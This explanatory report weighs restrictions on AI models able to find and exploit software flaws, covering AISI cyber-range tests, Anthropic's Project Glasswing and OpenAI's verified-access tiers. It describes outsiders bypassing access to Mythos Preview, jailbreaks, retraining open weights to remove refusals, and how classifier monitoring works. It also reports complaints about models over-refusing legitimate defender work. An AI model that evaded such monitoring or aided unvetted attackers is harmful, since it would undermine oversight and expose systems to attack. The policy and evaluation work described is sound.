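# Restricting AI models that can hack: necessary correction or costly overreaction?

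## What the dispute is about

In 2026 AI models became able to find serious flaws in software and build working attacks on them with little human help. Their developers, and then governments, began to limit who could use them. Officials and analysts who worry most about criminals and hostile states call the limits necessary. Many technology executives, security practitioners and supporters of open software reply that the limits slow down the people who protect computers, drive customers away from American companies, and fail to stop attackers, who can turn to another model. The two sides disagree about facts, above all how much any such "cyber-capable" model adds to what attackers can already do. They also disagree about who should bear the harm if estimates of this turn out to be wrong.

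### How an attack proceeds

An attack on software usually starts with a vulnerability, a flaw that an outsider can use. For example, a program might reserve memory for a name of a hundred characters but never check the length, so a longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory. Attackers look for such mistakes by reading the program's code or by giving the program strange inputs until it fails. A flaw that someone finds or uses before a fix exists is called a zero-day.

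Crashing a program is only a nuisance. To do more, the attacker needs an exploit. In this example, that is an input whose overflow lands exactly where the computer reads its next instruction, making it run the attacker's commands. Modern systems have protections against this, so a working exploit may have to chain several flaws together.

The next step is delivery, in which the attacker can send the exploit to a server that faces the internet, or trick an employee into opening a file or giving up a password (phishing). The first machine breached is seldom the one the attacker wants, so the attacker looks for stored passwords, gains an administrator's rights and moves across the network to the data worth stealing or the systems worth locking. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, describes such attacks as quick to carry out but slow to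 prepare, with the most sophisticated taking months and thousands of hours of labour. Cheap AI labour would make that preparation faster.

Models learned these steps unevenly. They were good at finding flaws early on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. Writing exploits is harder for them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, cites a July 2026 assessment of a model that anyone can download, carried out by AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies. That model did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in an average of twenty. Models can help with delivery by writing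 convincing phishing messages, but *SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, still lists access to the target and operational judgement among the things an attacker has to supply.

The evidence has changed most on the last step, moving through a network. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, and that models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from simple errors. AISI tests this ability with "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. As AISI explained in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its early ranges had no defences and the model started with a foothold inside the network. Both conditions made the attack easier. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges.

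AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 runs out of 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what they can do for someone who has got past the safeguards, which is more than an ordinary customer gets.

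Breaking into a simulated network doesn't show that a model could break into a real bank, but attackers are already using AI that isn't fully autonomous. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea using AI agents to scout targets, exploit flaws, move through networks and steal data.

### The same skill on both sides

Each of these skills has a legitimate use. A company has to find the flaws in its product before it can fix them, and it runs the same search an attacker would. It often needs working exploits too, because a list of four hundred suspected bugs is not much help until someone shows which ones let an intruder in. AISI set models to attack its own live systems, and its staff report that several broke in through critical flaws nobody had known about. The most capable models chained flaws together and reached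 data they weren't authorized to see. AISI then fixed the flaws, but up to that point the models' work was much the same as it would have been for an attacker.

This dual-use problem makes it hard to build the obvious remedy, a model that helps defenders and refuses attackers. Withers gives reasons why either group might gain more from a model that helps both. Defenders have too much to watch and too little time, and AI helps with both. They can also share tools and data openly, which attackers usually can't. But an attacker needs to find only one of the many ways in that a defender has to cover, and if the best models are expensive to run, the attacker can spend the whole budget on one target. Attackers can also tolerate an unreliable tool, whereas a hospital can't risk using one on its patient records.

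Repairs also take time, because someone has to write and test the fix, and then thousands of organisations have to install it. During this patch gap, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what the flaw was, and attack everyone who has not updated. According to Withers, attackers needed days or weeks to do this in 2025, and the time was falling. However, Bengio and colleagues report that a model's success at analysing source code does not reliably carry over to systems whose code it cannot see. This helps companies that keep their code private, but not the many that depend on software anyone can read.

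### Closed and open-weight models

How far a developer can police any of this depends on where the model runs. A closed model stays on computers that the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can watch those requests, refuse some of them and cut a customer off. With an open-weight model the developer publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with enough hardware can run a private copy. (Open-*source* models should go further, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains, and include enough information and code for outsiders to study and modify them.)

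The owner of a copy of a model can retrain it until it stops refusing requests, and no one else sees what it does. Bengio and colleagues consider this a basic limit on safeguards, because attackers can work offline without oversight. The same privacy appeals to a bank with confidential records, which can run the model in its own building.

### The kinds of restriction

The mildest restriction is a filter on a public model. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, adds a classifier (a second model that screens requests or answers and blocks the risky ones), and closes accounts that look criminal. It can loosen a filter as quickly as it tightened it. Filtering accurately is difficult because a system administrator and a thief can ask the same question about how a newly published flaw works. Withers judged in 2025 that no technique was yet robust, that even moderately sophisticated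 adversaries could find a jailbreak (a way to get the forbidden help anyway), and that the most aggressive attempts to suppress a skill tended to damage related useful ones.

Under trusted access, the developer decides what to allow based on the user rather than the individual request. It checks a user's identity or purpose, gives stronger capabilities to those who pass, and can add or remove users at any time. This is hardest on people who have a good reason to ask but can't easily document who they are or why they need access, such as a volunteer who maintains a widely used program or a small firm abroad.

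A developer can also delay a release or limit it to a short list of organisations. Withers calls this phased distribution. The maintainers of the most critical software get the tool first and fix the flaws it finds before everyone else has it. OpenAI set the early precedent in 2019, when it published only a small version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages over nine months and said at the end that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

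The developer can end a delay, but other defenders will still have spent those months without the tool. The delay gives defenders with early access a head start only until attackers can get something as good elsewhere. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI added that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps at the frontier. Withers asks whether a stronger model finds every flaw a weaker one would, an uncertainty that few others in the dispute mention. If it does, defenders with early access can close every hole that attackers with older models could use. If weaker models sometimes find flaws that the stronger one misses, as happens among human researchers,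 some holes will stay open however long the head start is.

Up to this point the developer decides, but a government order takes that decision away. The government may forbid sales to foreigners, as the United States did in June 2026 with an export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or require approval before release. A developer that thinks the order is a mistake has to persuade the office that issued it or a court. The government can withdraw the order, but customers who have signed with a foreign supplier in the meantime may not come back.

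The strictest measure is a limit on publishing model weights. A developer can adopt one for its own models, and a government could impose one on everyone in its jurisdiction. A limit is easy to lift later, but both sides accept that publication is irreversible. Supporters of limits argue that this calls for caution before publishing. Opponents point out that it also applies to the strong weights from other countries already in circulation, which no domestic rule can recall.

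### Who counts what as the main cost

Security hawks worry most about misuse and about adversaries gaining access to powerful models. Anthropic expressed a version of this view in a July 2026 statement. It worried most that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States, and second that someone would use a powerful model for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Security hawks consider a few months of lost sales minor compared with these risks.

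Industry executives point to lost sales and lost time. A customer who cannot get a model, or whose model keeps refusing legitimate work, buys from a competitor, which may be Chinese. Price already gives customers a reason to switch. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, saying that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

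Open-source advocates object mainly that restrictions would concentrate AI in a handful of closed models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, argues that such models would become "single points of failure", and that defenders need models comparable to those the attackers use. The signatories grant that developers can't control weights once they are released, but think the risk is worth taking.

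Some companies don't fit neatly into one camp. Google and OpenAI, which make their money from closed models, joined the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), but Anthropic did not. Yet Anthropic says that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and it calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. It wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. A developer can hold back its own model and still oppose a government order to do so, because it can reverse its own decision. Most of these positions also suit the business interests of the companies that hold them. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic competes with models that are free to download.

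### Marginal risk

Restricting a dangerous model is pointless if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The useful measure is therefore marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what attackers could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turned this idea into a procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps: specify the threat, estimate the risk that exists without the open model, examine the existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, ask how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. The first paper applied the procedure to automated vulnerability discovery and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. That judgment was about the models of its time, and it has held up less well than the procedure.

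Estimates of how much risk AI adds depend heavily on the baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk in particular scenarios, such as a ransomware attack on a small firm through its public website, first with no significant use of AI and then with every attacker using it fully. The difference measures what AI as a whole adds. Judging a single release or restriction requires a baseline that includes all the other models attackers can already get, and that baseline changes every time someone publishes a new one.

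Judging a restriction means weighing the harm it prevents, by keeping a capability from attackers who could not get it elsewhere, against the protection defenders lose while they wait for access and the business lost to rivals who do not wait. Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. An intelligence service with its own experts and models loses little if the developer refuses it access, but a ransomware gang with money and nobody who can write exploits loses a great deal. The restriction prevents the gang's attacks. If an equally good open-weight model is already out, however, the gang can download it, and the restriction mainly hurts hospitals that kept to the approved product.

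The costs of a restriction are easier to measure than its benefits. A company can count its cancelled contracts, and a security team can log the requests that a filter wrongly blocked, but an attack that never happened leaves no such record. Even attacks that do happen are hard to interpret, because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, a rise in their number may come from AI or simply from better detection. Opponents of a restriction will therefore tend to have better figures than its supporters, whichever side is right.

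## How Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to sell to the public. The model's skill at programming had made it better than all but the best human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that it had already found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, the model chained several flaws together so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

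Maintainers had fixed those three by the time of the announcement. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, which lets outsiders check later that the company had them in April.

Anthropic held the model back because it expected other developers to build similar ones soon, and thought some of them might not be careful. A limited release would give defenders a head start. Anthropic also had no safeguards that could reliably stop customers from using Mythos Preview to attack people. During the limited release, it planned to test new safeguards on a weaker model, and hoped to release models of this class widely once the safeguards worked.

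### Who got access

Anthropic called the scheme Project Glasswing. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own products and open-source code for flaws, and test their own systems by attacking them.

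Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days. It vetted the partners and used classifiers to monitor for misuse, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in the model's safety documentation.

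At the end of April, the administration objected to Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that capacity was not a constraint and that it was discussing new partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

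A month later the company went well past 70 when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations. On October 6 it moved the Glasswing members into a broader programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

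### What the model could do in tests

AISI tested the model independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were puzzles in which the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model's results were still improving near that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens would probably get further.

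The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial control system. A month later, AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

Both simulations were among AISI's early, undefended ranges, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

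Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks than about its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives results from two academic tests of this skill. ExploitBench uses 41 old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview got V8 to run the attacker's own code in 21 cases. No other model did this with the same tools, though one did it twice with special tools of its own. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software, with a two-hour limit and some standard protections switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Anthropic's own staff ran the Claude models in both tests, but ExploitBench's developers checked the transcripts.

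The study most relevant to the restriction is *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which measured how quickly Anthropic's models could turn a published fix into a working exploit. Attackers can work backwards from a fix during the patch gap, before users have installed it. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix that would have stopped it.

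The researchers began with 18 fixes to the JavaScript engine in Firefox. For each fix, they gave the model the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. They removed Mozilla's test for the bug because it would have revealed the answer, and they gave the model no internet access. The model had three tries to crash the old version and three more to turn the crash into an exploit. A successful exploit had to read a secret from a file that the engine shouldn't be able to reach, and had to fail on the fixed version.

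Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the 18 fixes and working exploits for 8. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, the best of the public models, produced two working exploits with its safeguards off. The fix for each of these flaws was typically in Mozilla's public code for 19 days before users received it in a release.

Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. The researchers chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, each of which could let an ordinary user gain full control. For each flaw, they gave the models the compiled files, Microsoft's short public notice, and a rough reconstruction of the code made by standard software. Mythos Preview crashed the machine using 18 of the flaws and took full control using 8. No other model took full control using any of them. The eight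 attacks cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview crashed the machine using 13 of those.

These samples were small, and a real attacker would have more to do. Xiao and colleagues attacked the Firefox engine on its own. In the real browser, an attacker would also have to escape the sandbox that confines each web page. The Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker would also have to choose targets, reach them and avoid detection.

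Still, the results are a further reason, beyond the zero-days, to give defenders a head start. Glasswing was about to produce thousands of fixes, and publishing them is much safer while few attackers have a model that can turn a fix into an exploit overnight.

### Finding and fixing

Six weeks into the project, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model considered high or critical in severity, according to the May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic did not give a total for how many flaws the partners had fixed.

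Records are better for open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. By May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them, or nearly so. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

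In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a well-known security expert, wrote that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, that something about the data was "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic explained that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, that some fix flaws without announcing it, and that many had more reports than they could handle. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

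The first part of that explanation no longer holds. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 flaws of all severities as reported and 97 as fixed on May 22. By November 2, the same dashboard listed 5,087 as reported and 629 as fixed (Anthropic, 2026). Even if all 629 fixes had been for flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of the flaws reported by that date would still have been unfixed more than five months later. The share would be somewhat lower without the reports that Anthropic later withdrew as duplicates.

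Of the 37,966 possible flaws on the November dashboard, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 1,862 of the confirmed flaws to maintainers, and had sent them another 3,225 reports without outside review. That left about 4,100 confirmed flaws unreported, though some of these were duplicates.

In late summer, Garrity, of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, went through the individual entries behind the totals. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Maintainers also rated the flaws as less severe than Claude did. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Five reported vulnerabilities in curl, a common tool for transferring data, turned out to be one real vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three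 false alarms.

Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of the reviewed findings were real, because the list had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That inference is weaker, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says an entry can count as withdrawn merely because someone edited its details. But the same page says Anthropic's accuracy figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, so the figure overstates how many useful reports maintainers received.

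Mozilla fixed bugs much faster. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla had fixed 22 in version 148 after a search with Opus 4.6. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Some were 15 or 20 years old. Across all its methods, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. That is about four times as many as the maintainers of all 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard were fixing in a month.

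More than 100 people contributed code to this effort, and some worked long days for months. The team had also built software that ran the model on one file after another, made it prove each bug with a test, removed duplicates and sent the results to the right engineers. They developed it with Opus 4.6, which had already found many flaws, so the jump from 22 to 271 reflects better tooling as well as a better model. Mozilla advised other teams to start with whatever models they could get.

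Most of the 271 bugs would not, on their own, have let an attacker take over a computer, and Mozilla doesn't usually build exploits to find out which ones would work as part of a chain. In the logs, the model also repeatedly tried an escape route that Mozilla had already closed with a single design change. Mozilla's team was still optimistic, because it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It also argued that a program contains a finite number of flaws, which defenders can now hope to find.

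That may well be true of Firefox, which has paid staff who know the code. A volunteer who maintains a compression library in the evenings also has a finite number of flaws to fix, but doesn't have a hundred colleagues to help. Anthropic made the same comparison in May, reporting that companies using its public Opus 4.7 model on their own code had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck for either group, but outside well-staffed companies there was a severe shortage of people to check and fix them.

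### What a head start buys

The dashboard shows that the number of fixes rose from 97 on May 22 to 629 on November 2, or about 99 a month. For a rough estimate, suppose that the maintainers had received all 5,087 reports on the first day, received no more after that, and worked at this rate throughout.

| Head start | Flaws fixed | Share of the 5,087 reported |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 396 | 8% |
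| 7 months | 693 | 14% |
| 12 months | 1,188 | 23% |

AISI estimates the open-weight lag at four to seven months. In June, Anthropic guessed that it would take at most twelve months for many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview. The calculation roughly matches what happened, as maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported flaws nearly seven months after the April announcement.

These shares may be too low, because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make quietly. Maintainers also seem to fix the worst flaws first. In May they had fixed 14% of the serious ones reported to them but only 6% of the total. But if Garrity's count is right, the shares fall by about half. They also leave out the tens of thousands of possible flaws that nobody had reported yet. Even a year's work would fix only about 3% of all 37,966. A fix also doesn't protect people who haven't installed it.

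Historically, attackers have exploited only 5 or 6% of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, which also warns that models like Mythos could make exploitation much easier. A flaw that only Anthropic knows about does no harm until someone else finds it. But other people do find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

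A longer delay seems to be a poor substitute for faster repair. At 99 fixes a month, three extra months would raise the share of reported flaws that get fixed by only six percentage points. To clear the reported flaws within a year, maintainers would have to work more than four times as fast. Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, and many partners were already using the model to write fixes. The dashboard shows no improvement so far, with maintainers making about 100 fixes a month between May and late August and slightly fewer after that.

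### The objections

Some independent observers accepted Anthropic's decision from the start, including Willison (2026), a developer who published the blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* on the day of the announcement. Others thought that the company had protected the wrong people, or too few of them. Just Security pointed to schools, hospitals and utilities that can't afford good defences and often run old systems for which no fixes exist. It expected many of them to move to cloud services run by a few large companies with early access, which would make them safer but concentrate responsibility for everyone's security in those companies. European governments also asked why a private American company should decide who could protect themselves.

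A hospital can benefit from Mythos Preview without having access to it. If Microsoft uses the model to find and fix a flaw in Windows, every Windows user can install the fix, which is a good reason to begin with the makers of widely used software. But their fixes don't help with programs that a hospital wrote for itself, or a scanner whose manufacturer stopped updating it ten years ago. Anthropic partly conceded this when it extended access to healthcare and water companies in June, and wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools.

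On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had bypassed the restriction and had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Its members shared information about unreleased models in a private online chat, and one worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), they guessed where to find the model using details of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked in an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems. It also said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected, The Next Web reported.

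The group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks, and they never had the weights, so Anthropic could in principle cut them off. But they still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later. Hobbyists who show their work to journalists are less dangerous than a foreign intelligence service, which would have kept quiet. Even with a few stolen accounts, restricting access is much better than a public release, though the incident suggests that it was hard to secure access for the 200 organisations that later had it, each with its own contractors.

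Within weeks of the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on AISI's tests, although The Decoder notes that Mythos Preview still completed slightly more steps of the simulated corporate attack. Anthropic had expected rivals to need longer. If the point of withholding a model is that nobody else has a comparable one, that advantage was nearly gone before the partners had finished their first searches.

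Defenders still kept some of their advantage after Anthropic lost its technical lead, because OpenAI also limited its strongest cyber capabilities to users it had vetted. Their head start depends on the least careful developer with a comparable model, so an open-weight release such as GLM-5.3 threatens it more than GPT-5.5 does.

A more basic complaint is that Mythos Preview was never as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. Schneier called the project a public-relations success and said it was "just not true" that the model was better than others at finding vulnerabilities. Schneier has a point, since Anthropic itself says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, and Mozilla was getting good results before it had Mythos Preview. But Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected about fifteen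 cyber benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in exploit development. The results on V8 and Windows support that judgment. The evidence of an advance is therefore stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Exploitation matters more to attackers than to defenders, who can often fix a bug without knowing how to exploit it.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, responded to a different fear in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. In the week of the announcement, people had begun to argue that an open-weight version of Mythos would arrive before the world's software was ready, and that governments should act against open models. Lambert replied that similar fears about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had passed. Lambert also expected open models to fall further behind in general ability, and considered a 6-to-18-month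 delay between closed and open models a good balance because it gives people time to see what a new capability does.

Lambert's main argument was that a model of this size is free to download but expensive to run. Lambert roughly guessed that it would take about a hundred high-end Nvidia chips and $10,000 a day. At that cost, the model would give the best attackers better tools without "handing a nuke to every teenager". The expense probably would keep it from teenagers, but ransomware gangs could afford to rent the machines for a week, and Lambert admitted that many groups would still have the means. Two months later, Xiao and colleagues published a figure of $2,000 for a Windows exploit, which makes the cost look smaller still.

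Lambert acknowledged that it was unclear how much special expertise had gone into the model or how bad the world's software was, and that hacking might be the point at which releasing a powerful model's weights becomes hard to defend. Lambert also asked how much people could fix with a few months of private access, and what would never get fixed. The dashboard's current data on this is discouraging for open-source software.

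That answer supports arguments both for and against restricting these models. If most flaws are still open when attackers catch up, an open-weight model of this kind could do more damage than Lambert hoped, but closed access for a few partners will also have failed to get the repairs done. Lambert had argued that relying on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure was untenable. Strong open models would let outsiders measure the danger themselves, and organisations could adapt them to protect their own systems. Lambert wanted any limits to target specific dangerous skills, because a country that banned open models in general would lose its influence over the technology, probably for good, while other countries kept building them.

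## OpenAI's verified access for security work

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is almost as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, but OpenAI sold it to anyone, with filters on the riskier kinds of security work. It removed some of those filters for people who verified their identity, under a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI later made the scheme part of Daybreak, its set of security products.

The scheme began in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), filters that could not distinguish defenders from attackers had hindered legitimate work. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, while a smaller, invitation-only programme offered models that refused fewer requests.

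On April 14, a week after the launch of Project Glasswing, OpenAI expanded its verified-access scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

### What each level unlocked

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, and its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access. The paper's examples used a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. An ordinary user who asked for a working exploit got a warning or a refusal, sometimes with an offer of safer help, such as a scanner to check a site for the flaw. A verified defender got the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but the model refused if that defender then asked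 it to attack a live website. At the third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to such a request and took over a test server in the demonstration.

Defenders have good reasons to make all these requests. A company that has installed a fix can run the exploit to check that it now fails, and penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, often have to work on live ones. But the model can't verify that the website's owner has agreed. OpenAI therefore required stronger verification for the third level and first opened it only to defenders of critical infrastructure. At the second level, it still blocked help with stealing passwords, hiding inside a network, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems.

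At first, GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more skilled. The full version, released in June, was also better at hacking. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that it scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, followed in August and was specially trained to find zero-days and chain exploits. OpenAI used it to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that could be used together, and reported them to Google.

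OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95.0% of them and GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for verified users at the lower level. Verification at that level switched off the external filters, but the model still refused because of its training.

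Many defenders had complained about refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The figures support their complaints, at least for advanced work, where GPT-5.5-Cyber refused more than two in five requests even though OpenAI had vetted everyone who could use it.

The 95% figure also means that GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses very little. One request in OpenAI's demonstration was for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password protection and decrypts a browser's cookies. Such a program could be useful to both penetration testers and thieves. At this level, safety depends mostly on which users OpenAI admits and how closely it watches them.

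### How OpenAI monitors use

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a safety document published with the model, describes two stages of automatic monitoring. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks the answer if the risk is high. For people outside the trusted-access scheme, the second model also blocks large automated searches for vulnerabilities and attempts to chain exploits together.

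OpenAI also looks for patterns across an account. Enough warnings lead to an automated review and sometimes a human one. The company can then tighten the filters, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or ban the account. These checks matter because the model's own refusals are imperfect. On difficult examples from real use, GPT-5.5 followed OpenAI's cyber policy 92.8% of the time, down from 96.4% for GPT-5.4.

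Monitoring reduces customers' privacy. Some business customers arrange for OpenAI to keep no record of their requests, but OpenAI warned in April that it might limit this option for the permissive models. That could be a problem for a security firm that has promised to keep a client's unreleased code confidential.

Verified accounts are also an attractive target for thieves. From June, OpenAI required phishing-resistant logins for individuals with access to its most permissive models, and from September it required a physical security key for every individual Daybreak account.

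### AISI's tests and the jailbreak

AISI tested GPT-5.5 on 95 hacking puzzles at four levels of difficulty. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level puzzles on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The older GPT-5.4 solved 52.4%. In April, AISI had reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview.

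The Last Ones is AISI's simulated attack on an undefended company network. The model starts without passwords and must get through about 20 machines to reach a protected database. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview, but the difference is too small to show which model was better. GPT-5.5 failed the industrial simulation, Cooling Tower.

Other tests were less alarming. CAISI's experts found GPT-5.5 only marginally better than GPT-5.3-Codex at tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws. When OpenAI ran the model for days against real, well-protected software, including browsers, it found promising crashes but never built a complete exploit. However, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, judged that GPT-5.5 would significantly help a novice or moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability High, one step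 below Critical, the level for models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

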